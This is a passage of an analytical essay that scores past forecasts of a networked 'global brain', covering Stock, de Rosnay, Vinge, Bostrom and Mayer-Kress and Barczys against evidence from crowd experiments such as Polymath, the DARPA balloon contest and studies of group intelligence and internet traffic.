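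Turchin thought the same step had happened repeatedly in the evolution of the mind, as when reflexes came to control movement, and that people might one day join their nervous systems directly. Stock and de Rosnay could say that humanity had plainly multiplied and specialised. Control is more doubtful, because the internet carries messages between people but does little to regulate what they do. Governments and markets regulate more, although no government controls all of humanity and nobody sets a market's goals. Turchin's theory also includes no rate or threshold for predicting when another transition is due.

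De Rosnay faces a further difficulty, because the organism he described needs two kinds of union at once. One joins unlike partners, people and machines, and the better model for it is the merger of different kinds of microbe that produced complex cells. The other joins many similar partners, as in Turchin's scheme.

### Why people are not like cells

The most damaging criticism came from inside the movement. In "Selection of Organization at the Social Level" (1995), Francis Heylighen and the American psychologist Donald Campbell used Turchin's own concept to argue that competition among members stops societies from becoming organisms.

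Nearly all the cells in an animal descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes. A skin cell that dies without descendants loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because an egg or sperm cell passes on the same genes. Worker ants are mostly sterile, so they can spread their genes only by helping relatives to breed. By contrast, any person may have children, and most of their fellow citizens are not close relatives, so people who cooperate are also rivals for mates, food and status. Natural selection therefore keeps some selfishness in human nature however useful cooperation becomes.

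Heylighen and Campbell thought large societies were possible despite this. They discussed four restraints, all imperfect: people watching one another, conscience, law and markets. Neighbours can watch each other in a village but hardly across a planet, and the officials who enforce the law have their own interests.

In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen compared human society with sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone or together. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't favour the forecast. When food runs out, the amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* crawl together and form a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of them die to make the stalk. When unrelated strains mix, some put fewer of their cells into the stalk and more into the spores, so they benefit from the deaths of other strains' cells.

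John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry derived similar conditions from biology in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, also published in 1995. They noticed that after many transitions, units that once reproduced independently can reproduce only as part of a whole. The units divide labour, and a new way of passing on information often appears. Selection among the units must also not break up the whole. Humanity meets some of these conditions very well.

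| Condition | Cells of an animal | Honeybee colony | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units reproduce only through the whole | Yes | Mostly; workers rarely lay eggs | No |
| Labour is divided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new way of passing on information | Yes, settings that switch genes on and off | Limited, dances and scents | Yes, language and writing |
| The whole restrains selfish parts | Mostly; cancer is the exception | Mostly; workers eat each other's eggs | Partly, through law and custom |

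Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted human society with language as a major transition. In their view, people made this transition without becoming a single organism. The internet extends what language began, but it doesn't make people reproduce only as part of a larger whole.

Stock's account of progress makes the problem worse. In Moravec's summary, Metaman evolves quickly through internal competition, with market decisions selecting the best devices and methods. But in a body, cells that outgrow their neighbours are usually a tumour. Stock could point to immune cells, whose competition makes the body healthier, but they all depend on the body's survival whichever of them wins, whereas a firm or a country can gain from its neighbour's ruin.

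Reviewers of de Rosnay saw the same gap without using any biology. Resch objected that de Rosnay had no answer to free riders, because he gave a true egoist no reason to change. Resch also pointed out that de Rosnay would not need to ask for regulation and education if people could easily see how they ought to act. In its 2000 review of the English edition, *The Symbiotic Man*, Publishers Weekly also found that he overestimated people's willingness to give up private interests.

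The best reply is that people can give information away and still have it, unlike food. According to Futuribles, de Rosnay had stressed in his earlier book *The Macroscope* that exchanging information is not a zero-sum game. In the 1998 interview he described a creative work as a store of saved time, because the author spends months on it and everyone else can use a copy immediately. He thought people who gave work away on the internet were already getting more valuable information in return.

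Easy copying helps people cooperate, and free software and Wikipedia both depend on it. It doesn't remove the conflict, though, or give cheats a reason to stop. People still compete for land, money and office, and online they compete for attention, since an hour spent on one page can't be spent on another. Some information, such as a military plan, is valuable only while rivals lack it. A false rumour is as easy to copy as a recipe, and its author may profit from it.

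### Shutdowns, filters and polarisation

If networks were binding humanity into one body, cutting off a part should have become harder. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued that the internet offered no simple way to control borders and would force nations to work together (Center for Future Consciousness, 2023).

Governments have found fairly simple ways to disconnect people from the internet. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. The count doesn't measure how fragmented the internet is as a whole, because it gives a few hours in one district the same weight as months across a province, and better monitoring finds more cases. Shutdowns also show that countries depend on the internet. When the Taliban cut off Afghanistan for about two days in September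 2025, flights stopped and banks could not work normally.

Filtering is less visible and more permanent. In *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (2021), Nguyen Phong Hoang and colleagues tested an average of 411 million domain names a day for nine months and found that China's filters blocked about 311,000. This proves that there is a border, but it doesn't measure how much people would read across it if the filtering stopped.

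Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested that directly in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), a field experiment with university students in Beijing. Free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news. Those who were also temporarily encouraged to read it kept reading after the encouragement ended, and their beliefs changed substantially. The students were not typical of China's population, but the result is a problem for any theory that relies on connection alone.

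The evidence on polarisation is more mixed than popular accounts suggest. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among older people, who used the internet least. In 2023 Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported that, in an experiment on more than 23,000 Facebook users during the 2020 election, cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on users' political attitudes. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that changing the number of hostile political posts shown to about 1,250 X users for ten days shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

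These experiments can isolate the effect of a change to a feed, but they are short, cover one country and leave everyone else's feed unchanged, so they can't measure what twenty years of social media did to a whole society. Two parties that quarrel online all day are also closely connected, so polarisation is not quite the opposite of integration.

Values are a better test, because Heylighen predicted in *The Global Superorganism* that a global consensus about values would develop in the coming decades. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 in *Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024). They found that national values had moved apart, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries pulling away from the rest. The surveys show that no such consensus had formed by 2022, but they can't show whether the internet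 slowed or hastened the divergence.

### Scoring the organism

De Rosnay's list of illnesses is a fair test of the performance claim because it includes the ozone hole and global warming, which no country can fix alone. The ozone layer is recovering. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, before the web existed, governments used ordinary diplomacy and scientific advice to agree to phase out the chemicals that damage it. Warming continues, and the Global Carbon Project put carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at a record 38 billion tonnes in 2025, compared with under 24 billion in 1995, when *L'homme symbiotique* was published.

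Stock counted governments and science as part of Metaman's brain, so the protection of the ozone layer counts as a success for his forecast, and his claim about the brain's performance is "partly met". De Rosnay expected collective intelligence on the networks to be an important factor in solving such problems. His claim is "not met" for global warming, the largest of them.

The connection claim is "met" for both authors, since most people are online and most stored information is digital. Hilbert and López estimated that the digital share was already 94% in 2007. This also roughly satisfies Stock's condition for Metaman to have a mind. If he meant only that a superorganism with an electronic memory counts as having a mind, his forecast came true by definition. He gave no way to recognise a mind in any stronger sense. In its 1993 review of *Metaman*, Publishers Weekly complained that the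 book failed to establish Metaman as more than a metaphor. The single-mind claim is "not testable" in Stock's version, and de Rosnay's is no more testable because it has a millennium left to come true.

Stock and de Rosnay both claimed that growing interdependence would itself turn people into parts of a whole. People and states did become more interdependent, but they went on competing through the same networks that joined them, so this route claim is "not met". De Rosnay half expected this, writing in *The Symbiotic Man* that the great challenge of the future would be human rather than technical.

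## Vernor Vinge: networks and their users become superhuman by 2030

Most forecasters of a global brain avoided dates, but Vernor Vinge gave a range of years. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium that March, forecast that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge called this event the *Singularity* because he thought existing models of the future would be useless beyond it. He thought it could come about in several ways, including through a network of computers and people.

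### Four routes and one window

Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks "(and their associated users)" might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they could reasonably count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The second route makes the users part of the entity that wakes up, along with the computers.

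He then wrote that he would be surprised "if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", meaning the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of the four routes. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence (AI) had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. Vinge never gave a date for the networks alone, so his forecast will be right if a laboratory builds a superhuman machine in 2029, even if networks and their users have contributed nothing as a group.

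Vinge based the window on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which he thought the first three routes largely depended. That is reasonable for the first route but less so for the second, since a faster computer doesn't make its user read or think any faster. He also described how the forecast could fail. If single nerve cells compute far more than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Progress in hardware would then level off in the early 2000s, and no computer or network would ever become superhumanly intelligent. Hardware did not level off then, so the forecast passed that test.

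Unlike Russell or Kelly, Vinge also specified what people would notice. Invention would accelerate out of control, and developments once expected in a million years would probably arrive within the next century. He thought people would be living in a "Post-Human era" within a month or two of the event, or perhaps a day or two. Networks and their users had caused no such change by late 2026, so the claim that they will wake up is "not met" so far, with four years of the window left. Vinge also remarked that even an internet that woke up along with all mankind could be seen as a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which the people of Earth have merged into a hive mind.

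### Would amplifying people be easier than building AI?

Vinge used the term *intelligence amplification* for both networks and close human–computer connections. He thought it was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Adding to human minds, he argued, ought to be easier than first working out what people really are and then building a machine that is all of that. He wrote in 1993 that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

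Vinge thought the internet was the fastest-moving project and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did. His evidence was Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that had been running since about 1980. He believed that computer systems would have broken under their own complexity if their administrators had not been able to consult the Usenet "group mind". An administrator with a baffling fault could describe it to thousands of others, one of whom had probably seen it before.

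This was a real gain, but mostly in memory, because the network connected people with questions to somebody on Usenet who already knew the answer. Vinge's bibliography contains a small example of the limits. He could not remember where the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed that we treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, so he asked on the net. He got pointers to articles about how to get along with extraterrestrials, but not the source. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a revised version of the paper, left out both the sentence about Usenet and the suggestion that the internet might become superhuman first. He may just have been cutting for length.

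The argument wrongly assumes that engineers must understand people before they can build a machine with similar abilities. Companies built today's language models by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the programs could predict human writing, and nobody fully understands how the models work. Evolution had solved the hard problems, as Vinge said, but people's writing contained enough of the solutions for a machine to learn from.

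Vinge himself proposed testing his idea in chess, by opening tournaments to teams of people and computers to see whether a person using a strong program could play better than the program alone. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a match of this kind against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who had computers too. For some years Vinge was right, and skill at working with the program counted for more than skill at chess. Chess programs then became so strong that a person could add little. Correspondence players are still allowed to consult them, and nearly all the games in recent correspondence world championships have been draws.

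The same pattern appears outside chess. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. People working with an AI system did better on average than people working without one, which is amplification in Vinge's sense. But they did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to help when the people were better than the system and to hurt when the system was better. Amplification therefore works best while machines are still worse than people at the task, and Vinge's claim that it is the easier way to reach superhuman ability is "not met" as of late 2026.

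### How Vinge's forecast changed

Vinge repeated his list of routes for almost twenty years, and the wording of the network route kept changing.

| Year | The network route | Other routes on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Large networks and their users "wake up" | AI; close human–computer connections; biology |
| 2005 | The internet itself attains "unquestioned life and intelligence" | AI; amplification, including biology; fine-grained distributed systems |
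| 2008 | Humanity, its networks, computers and databases work well enough to count as a superhuman being | AI; amplification; biomedical improvement; Digital Gaia |
| 2010 | "Computer Networks plus Humanity" | AI; amplification; Digital Gaia |

In notes for a talk at a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) recommended Gregory Stock's *Metaman* on the internet route. He now called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely non-catastrophic future. He also said that humanity as a whole is already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. If that counts as superhuman, the performance claim, like Teilhard's modest version of it, had come true before the internet and without anything waking up.

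The best-known restatement is Vinge (2008), *Signs of the singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces its five scenarios. In one of them, "Digital Gaia", a network of tiny processors embedded in ordinary objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. This network includes no people, unlike one that becomes superhuman together with its users. Vinge had blurred the two in 1993, when he wrote that if networks spread into enough devices, it might seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened. He listed them separately in 2005, and the 2008 name made the distinction clearer.

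In the 2008 list, the network has to be "sufficiently effective to be considered a superhuman being" rather than wake up. This criterion is about performance and doesn't specify who would judge it. By then Vinge seems to have expected machines to become superhuman first. In *Vernor Vinge*, a summary of Vinge's 2007 talk, Brand reports that AIs that had learned to educate themselves would drive the transformation.

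Vinge (2010) told a conference on applied AI that the Singularity was on schedule, with the same window of 2005 to 2030. But he conceded that the human side of the network route could never exceed a few billion people, however good the networks became, while the machine side had "a lot more headroom". If only the machines can keep improving, then more of the network's intelligence comes from them as it advances, and the second route turns into the first.

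In another talk that year, on networked political movements, Vinge (2010) discussed sabotage. He divided people into Makers and Breakers and thought the Breakers had an advantage, because it is always easier to break things than to make them. Ten years earlier, he would have expected vandals to cripple anything like Wikipedia, and its success had surprised him. He also warned that governments might wall off part of the network and encourage a nationalist movement inside it, which could then take their original policies beyond their control.

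In a talk to librarians, Vinge came closest to what happened. In his notes for the talk, Vinge (2011) pointed out that the whole Library of Congress in 1950 held perhaps 20 terabytes of text, which was no longer a large amount. He thought that many of the classical hopes for AI depended on bodies of text no bigger than humanity's written heritage, and mentioned what Google had achieved in translation with United Nations documents alone. He did not connect this with the idea that networks and their users could become superhuman. Vinge died in March 2024, and his forecast runs to 2030.

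### Bostrom's missing ingredient

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide readership, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated networks and organisations as one of five paths to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists the improvements he had in mind, such as better communication channels, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of combining what different people know.

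Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any *current* cognitive system across many very general fields. This is a stricter standard than Vinge's, because today's scientific community, which already outperforms any single person, is only the baseline to be exceeded. As an example, Bostrom imagined a planet with our technology and a million times our population, where hundreds of thousands of people as gifted as Newton or Einstein would be alive at once. Such a society would be a loosely integrated collective superintelligence, able to solve more problems than ours but still made up of separate minds.

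Bostrom's readers doubted that adding people would help so much. *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's notes on the next chapter, explains that a collective does best at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, but that its members must spend effort communicating. Ten times as many people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little faster. One commenter had counted significant discoveries from four published lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which he blamed on the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. His own first experiment had been simple, and each one after it was much harder.

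The first commenter's count was unpublished, but economists have found something similar. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that improving computer chips at the historical pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Whichever commenter is right about the cause, more researchers don't produce proportionally more progress.

Bostrom also considered the "seemingly more fanciful" idea that the internet might wake up and become a "virtual skull" for a single super-intellect. He called it "at least conceivable" in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*. The internet might accumulate computing power and everything else needed for explosive growth except one crucial ingredient. Once somebody added that ingredient, the internet might "blaze up with superintelligence".

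The argument depends on what the ingredient is, and Bostrom didn't say. If it is a program that can learn anything, then that program is an AI, and the internet is the material it learns from. Bostrom more or less accepted this. He thought the most plausible version was a long series of improvements to search, data formats and software agents, and he noted that this merges with the path of building AI directly. In *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a diagram of the book's argument, arrows lead from networks and organisations to AI and to the copying of whole brains in software.

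The argument has since had a partial test. By 2026 companies had connected very capable trained models to the web and given them search engines, software tools and enormous data centres. The web did not become a single intellect, and it remains many separate systems with different owners. Someone who likes Bostrom's picture can reply that these models still lack the crucial ingredient. That may be so, but until somebody says what the ingredient is, the same reply can be made whenever the web fails to become superintelligent.

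### Chess by vote

Vinge's forecast for networks is partly about performance, and several experiments bear on it. In June 1999 Microsoft arranged an internet chess game between Kasparov and "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The team had a day to choose each move. They discussed it on a public bulletin board, where Kasparov could read their plans, and then voted. Four young players advised them.

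Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had put more effort into the game than into any other in his life. The crowd was mostly amateurs and did remarkably well, but from the tenth move to the fiftieth it played exactly what one adviser, Irina Krush, recommended. Krush, the fifteen-year-old United States women's champion, combined her own analysis with the best from the bulletin board and from a group of Russian grandmasters. The crowd's main achievement was recognising that it should follow her, though it stopped doing so late in the game. Microsoft also had to discard a move that won the vote but would have given away the queen, because people had stuffed the ballot.

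In 2025 a later crowd did better, drawing with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. About 143,000 people took part on the website Chess.com, playing a form of chess that begins with the pieces shuffled. Nobody could be sure how many of the voters had secretly used a computer. The two games show that a crowd can play chess nearly as well as the best individual, but neither crowd won.

### Ten balloons in nine hours

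On 5 December 2009, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons in public places around the country and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A government intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from MIT found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

The team started only a few days before the contest and recruited almost 4,400 people, mostly in the last day and a half. Galen Pickard and colleagues explained the method in *Science* in 2011. The team promised $2,000 to the first person who reported a balloon's position, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on. Each payment was half the one before, so the total for a balloon would always be less than $4,000, and the total for all ten could not exceed the prize. Someone in Florida could therefore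 profit by recruiting a friend in Oregon, who would have been a rival if only the finder were paid. For one task on one day, this was a neat answer to the conflict between members' interests that Heylighen and Campbell thought would keep society from becoming an organism.

The Breakers also appeared in the balloon contest. The team received more than 200 reports of balloons, but only 30 to 40 were accurate, and some of the false ones came with doctored photographs. The organisers had to compare reports and check where the senders were. In another DARPA contest, in 2011, people had to piece together shredded documents. A team from the University of California, San Diego, let thousands of volunteers move the pieces online, but a few saboteurs kept scattering pieces others had joined. A small group of programmers in San Francisco won with software they had written for the job.

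### Mathematics in public

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, asked on his blog in January 2009 whether a large number of people could do mathematics together in the open. He proposed finding a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns a kind of noughts and crosses in many dimensions. For any fixed fraction of the cells, however small, every selection of that size includes a complete line if the board has enough dimensions. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

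Gowers announced after 37 days that the first *Polymath* project had succeeded, which was very fast by the standards of research mathematics. He and Michael Nielsen reported in *Nature* that 27 people had contributed about 800 substantive comments, totaling some 170,000 words. But 27 people is hardly a crowd, and a few experts did most of the work. The participants included Gowers and Terence Tao, both winners of the Fields Medal.

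A later Polymath project shows more clearly that such groups are good at improving a method once somebody else has found it. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone and almost unknown, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie less than 70 million apart. Polymath volunteers refined his argument and reduced the gap to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and a group that included him lowered it to 246.

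The most impressive recent example is the *Equational Theories Project*, which Tao started online in September 2024 and Matthew Bolan and colleagues described in a December 2025 paper. It began with 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as the rule that *x* times *y* equals *y* times *x*. The volunteers worked out whether each law implies each of the others, which meant answering 22,028,942 questions. Automatic provers settled the great majority, people invented new constructions for the hard cases, and a program called Lean checked every proof.

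Lean matters most here because it checks the proofs. In the first Polymath project, a competent person had to read each contribution, which limits how many people can join. When Lean does the checking, a stranger's proof can be trusted as much as a professor's, and a Breaker can't get a false one accepted. This is very close to the combined human and machine tool that Vinge hoped for in 1993. It also supports his later remark about headroom, since the provers produced most of the answers.

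### Is there an IQ for groups?

Anita Woolley and colleagues tried to measure the intelligence of groups the way psychologists measure it in individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single general factor. In a 2010 paper in *Science*, Woolley's team reported giving 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In the first of two studies, a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation between groups and predicted how well they later played draughts against a computer.

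Surprisingly, the average intelligence of a group's members, and that of its cleverest member, made little difference to its score. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when no one dominated the conversation, and when they included more women. The team attributed this last result largely to women's higher scores on the emotion-reading test.

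Other researchers disputed both claims. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed the published data in 2017 and argued that they gave little support to a single general factor. In the same year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people and found that the members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The factor is probably real, because this dataset is by far the largest, although Woolley and her collaborators have an obvious interest in the result. It probably depends more on members' ability than the first paper suggested.

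The dispute over the general factor matters less to Vinge's forecast than it seems, because the factor ranks groups against other groups, and a group can rank high without beating its own best member. The groups were also tiny, and five million people can't take turns speaking the way five can.

### Where a crowd beats its best member

In *The Task Space* (2025), Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues compared groups with their best member. They recruited 1,231 people online to do 20 different tasks at three levels of difficulty, either alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, the groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better, so there is no general answer to whether groups are smarter than individuals. This is the most useful recent study of the question, although its groups are far smaller than the crowds Vinge had in mind.

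Searching is the easiest task for a crowd. If each person has one chance in a thousand of passing a particular balloon, the chance that at least one of 4,400 people passes it is 1 − 0.999<sup>4400</sup>, or nearly 99%. In the same way, a question on Usenet about a strange computer fault reached many people, any of whom might have seen it before. The method depends on recognising the right answer when it comes in, which is why the false reports were such a nuisance.

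Estimating is another good case, because errors in opposite directions cancel. At a cattle show in Plymouth, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox once slaughtered and dressed. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Cancellation works only if people make different mistakes. If each guess has an error variance of σ² and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* guesses has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million guesses is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones.

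This is a problem for any forecast that relies on connection, because people in contact copy one another. Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions in 2011, and found that letting them see each other's answers made the answers more alike but not more accurate. Discussion can improve a group's estimate if no one person is at the centre of the network, as Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found in 2017, but online attention usually does have a centre.

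Prediction markets are a large-scale test of crowd wisdom, because traders see the current price and bet against it. In a 2025 paper, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections, with $2.4 billion at stake. They found that 93% of the markets on PredictIt, which capped the size of bets, did better than chance, compared with 67% on Polymarket, which handled far more money. The comparison is imperfect because the exchanges offered different questions, but it gives no sign that more money makes a crowd wiser.

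Crowds also do well when people can divide the work, check each piece easily and combine the results, as with an encyclopedia or 22 million algebra questions. They struggle with problems that one person has to understand as a whole. A strong chess plan takes several moves, and a majority can ruin it by changing its mind halfway through. Zhang's proof took years of concentration on one idea, and nobody has found a way to divide that kind of work among strangers.

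Networked crowds have therefore done some things that no individual could do and that ordinary organisations had not managed, so Vinge's performance claim is "partly met". They still fall well short of Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority across many general fields. Even a crowd that can find ten balloons in a day needs somebody to choose that task.

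## Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Cathleen Barczys: a sudden transition in network activity

In *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995) named signs of an emerging global brain that an engineer could look for in the internet's traffic. Unlike Vinge, they gave no dates for their forecast. Mayer-Kress studied complex systems at the University of Illinois. Barczys had written a doctoral thesis at Berkeley on human brain waves, so several of the signs come from the EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

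Mayer-Kress and Barczys started from Peter Russell's ten billion people and added computers, which they thought would both connect people and process information alongside them. In their analogy, a user with a workstation is the body of a nerve cell. The internet's lines are the cell's dendrites and axons (its input and output fibres), and a packet, a small block of transmitted data, is the signal that passes from one cell to the next. In a footnote, they allowed for the possibility of including other species, because they had discussed a point-and-click screen for killer whales at SeaWorld San Diego.

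They admitted that the analogy was imperfect, and packets are its weakest part. Neurons work by exchanging signals, but many packets just carry pieces of a file that one machine is copying from another, and users never see them. Traffic can therefore grow a great deal because files have become larger, even if nobody's thinking has changed.

### A threshold without numbers

Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted that the network would switch suddenly into a global-brain state once it passed a threshold. The threshold would depend on the number of nodes, the number of connections per node, the type of connection and the level of activity. They gave no value for any of these, and they didn't explain whether more of one could make up for less of another.

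Mathematicians can calculate some thresholds of this kind. In 1960 Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied networks whose links join nodes at random. If each node has *c* links on average, the share *S* of nodes in the largest connected cluster of a very big network satisfies *S* = 1 − e<sup>−*cS*</sup>. Below one link per node, the only solution is zero, so the network consists of small fragments. Above one link, a single large cluster appears and grows quickly, containing 58% of the nodes at 1.5 links and 80% at 2. But this cluster is only a large group of nodes with a path between any two of them. The internet had such a cluster long before 1994, and nobody has derived a similar threshold for intelligence.

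Mayer-Kress and Barczys mentioned one event that might count as a transition. The arrival of Mosaic, an early web browser with a simple graphical screen, sharply increased the growth of traffic on the main American trunk line because it made the web easy to use. They also expected the global brain to develop in stages, as nervous systems did in evolution, from a loose net of cells to small clusters and then to a central brain. This fits badly with a single sudden change, unless each stage has its own threshold.

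The number of internet hosts rose more than a hundredfold between January 1996 and January 2019, and no global-brain state appeared. But without a value for the threshold, anyone can say that it has not been reached yet, so the route claim is "not testable".

The claim that everyone would be connected is easier to score. Mayer-Kress and Barczys calculated that if the number of internet users kept growing at 90% a year, every human being would be online by 2001. They called this a simple extrapolation, but it was much too fast, since only about 8% of people were online that year. About three-quarters are online in 2026, so the claim is "partly met".

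### Delays and the speed of light

One sign was a fall in *latency*, the time a small message takes to reach another computer and come back. Mayer-Kress and Barczys measured it with the standard program ping. They hoped delays would approach the limit set by the speed of light, which they put at about 150 milliseconds for the whole globe. A round trip to the farthest point on Earth is about 40,000 km. Light covers that distance in 133 milliseconds in a vacuum and about 200 milliseconds in glass fibre, where it travels a third more slowly.

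The table compares their figures with typical round-trip times today between commercial data centres in the same regions. Their figures were presumably all measured from Urbana, Illinois. The last column gives the shortest possible time through a straight fibre.

| From Illinois to | 1994 | 2026, roughly | Minimum in fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, California | 70 ms | 50 ms | 30 ms |
| Germany | 300 ms | 110 ms | 70 ms |
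| Japan | 500 ms | 150 ms | 100 ms |
| Australia | 250 ms | 200 ms | 150 ms |

Data centres have better connections than most homes, so the comparison makes today's network look a little faster than it is for most people. Even so, delays have come close to the physical limit, so this sign has appeared. The authors thought that at such speeds it would no longer matter where data were stored or where a program ran, and for most office work it doesn't. People on different continents now edit the same document together.

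Mayer-Kress and Barczys also hoped for network delays similar to the brain's, but signals can't cross the planet that quickly. Groups of neurons involved in the same perception often fire in rhythm about 40 times a second. Mayer-Kress and Barczys loosely related this rhythm to a round trip of 25 milliseconds between neurons. In that time, light in fibre can go 2,500 km and back, roughly the distance from London to Moscow. By the same rule, a rhythm that spanned the planet would be limited to about five beats a second. A mind might run that slowly, but it couldn't use the rhythm on which they based their prediction.

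### Finding the one person who knows

Another sign was associative memory, in which a faint cue, such as a smell, brings back a whole scene. Mayer-Kress and Barczys explained it by the number of steps between neurons. If each neuron connects to *k* others and the connections don't overlap, *n* steps reach *k*<sup>*n*</sup> neurons. With ten billion neurons and *k* between 1,000 and 10,000, about three steps reach any of them. People who each know ten to a hundred others could likewise find, in five to ten phone calls, the one person in the world who knows the answer to a question. Mayer-Kress and Barczys expected links between web pages to work the same way, and thought five levels of references would be enough to make a reader a reasonable expert on a specific problem.

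Such short paths mostly exist but are hard to find. In 2003 Peter Dodds and colleagues asked volunteers to get an email to a stranger by passing it through acquaintances. Of 24,163 chains, 384 reached their targets, usually in a handful of steps. The rest stopped, apparently because people didn't bother to forward the message. Andrei Broder and colleagues mapped some 200 million web pages in 2000 and found that about three-quarters of the time, no route of links led from one randomly chosen page to another.

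Search engines solved the problem differently, with huge indexes that let people find pages without following links. A few half-remembered words now usually bring up the right page, so the web has a kind of associative memory. The people who write the pages still choose most of the links. Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen's proposal for links that learn was a separate idea.

### Bursts in an office in New Jersey

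The EEG contains a broad mixture of frequencies, with slow swings larger than fast ones. Engineers call this pattern *1/f noise*, because the power at each frequency *f* is roughly proportional to 1/*f*. The mixture broadens as a child grows up. Mayer-Kress and Barczys predicted that internet traffic would likewise spread over more frequencies as a global brain developed. They printed a few seconds of human EEG above a week of traffic between two points on the American trunk line.

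Engineers had already found 1/*f* noise in network traffic. Leland, Willinger and colleagues recorded the packets on local networks at Bellcore, a telephone research company in New Jersey, between 1989 and 1992, and published their findings in *On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic* (1993). Each of their four recordings lasted between 20 and 48 hours and contained about 28 million packets. The traffic was *self-similar*, meaning it looked much the same at every timescale. A burst that lasted an hour consisted of shorter bursts with lulls between them, and so on down to milliseconds.

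They measured this by averaging the traffic over blocks of *m* time intervals. The variance of the averages falls in proportion to *m*<sup>−β</sup>. For ordinary random traffic β is 1, so averaging over 100 intervals reduces the variance a hundredfold. In a typical hour of August 1989, β was about 0.4, and the same averaging reduced the variance only about sixfold. When β is below 1, the power at low frequencies is proportional to 1/*f*<sup>1−β</sup>, the pattern Mayer-Kress and Barczys had described in the brain. Researchers usually report the Hurst parameter, *H* = 1 − β/2, which was 0.8 for the August 1989 traffic. It is 0.5 for ordinary random traffic and approaches 1 as the bursts persist over longer times.

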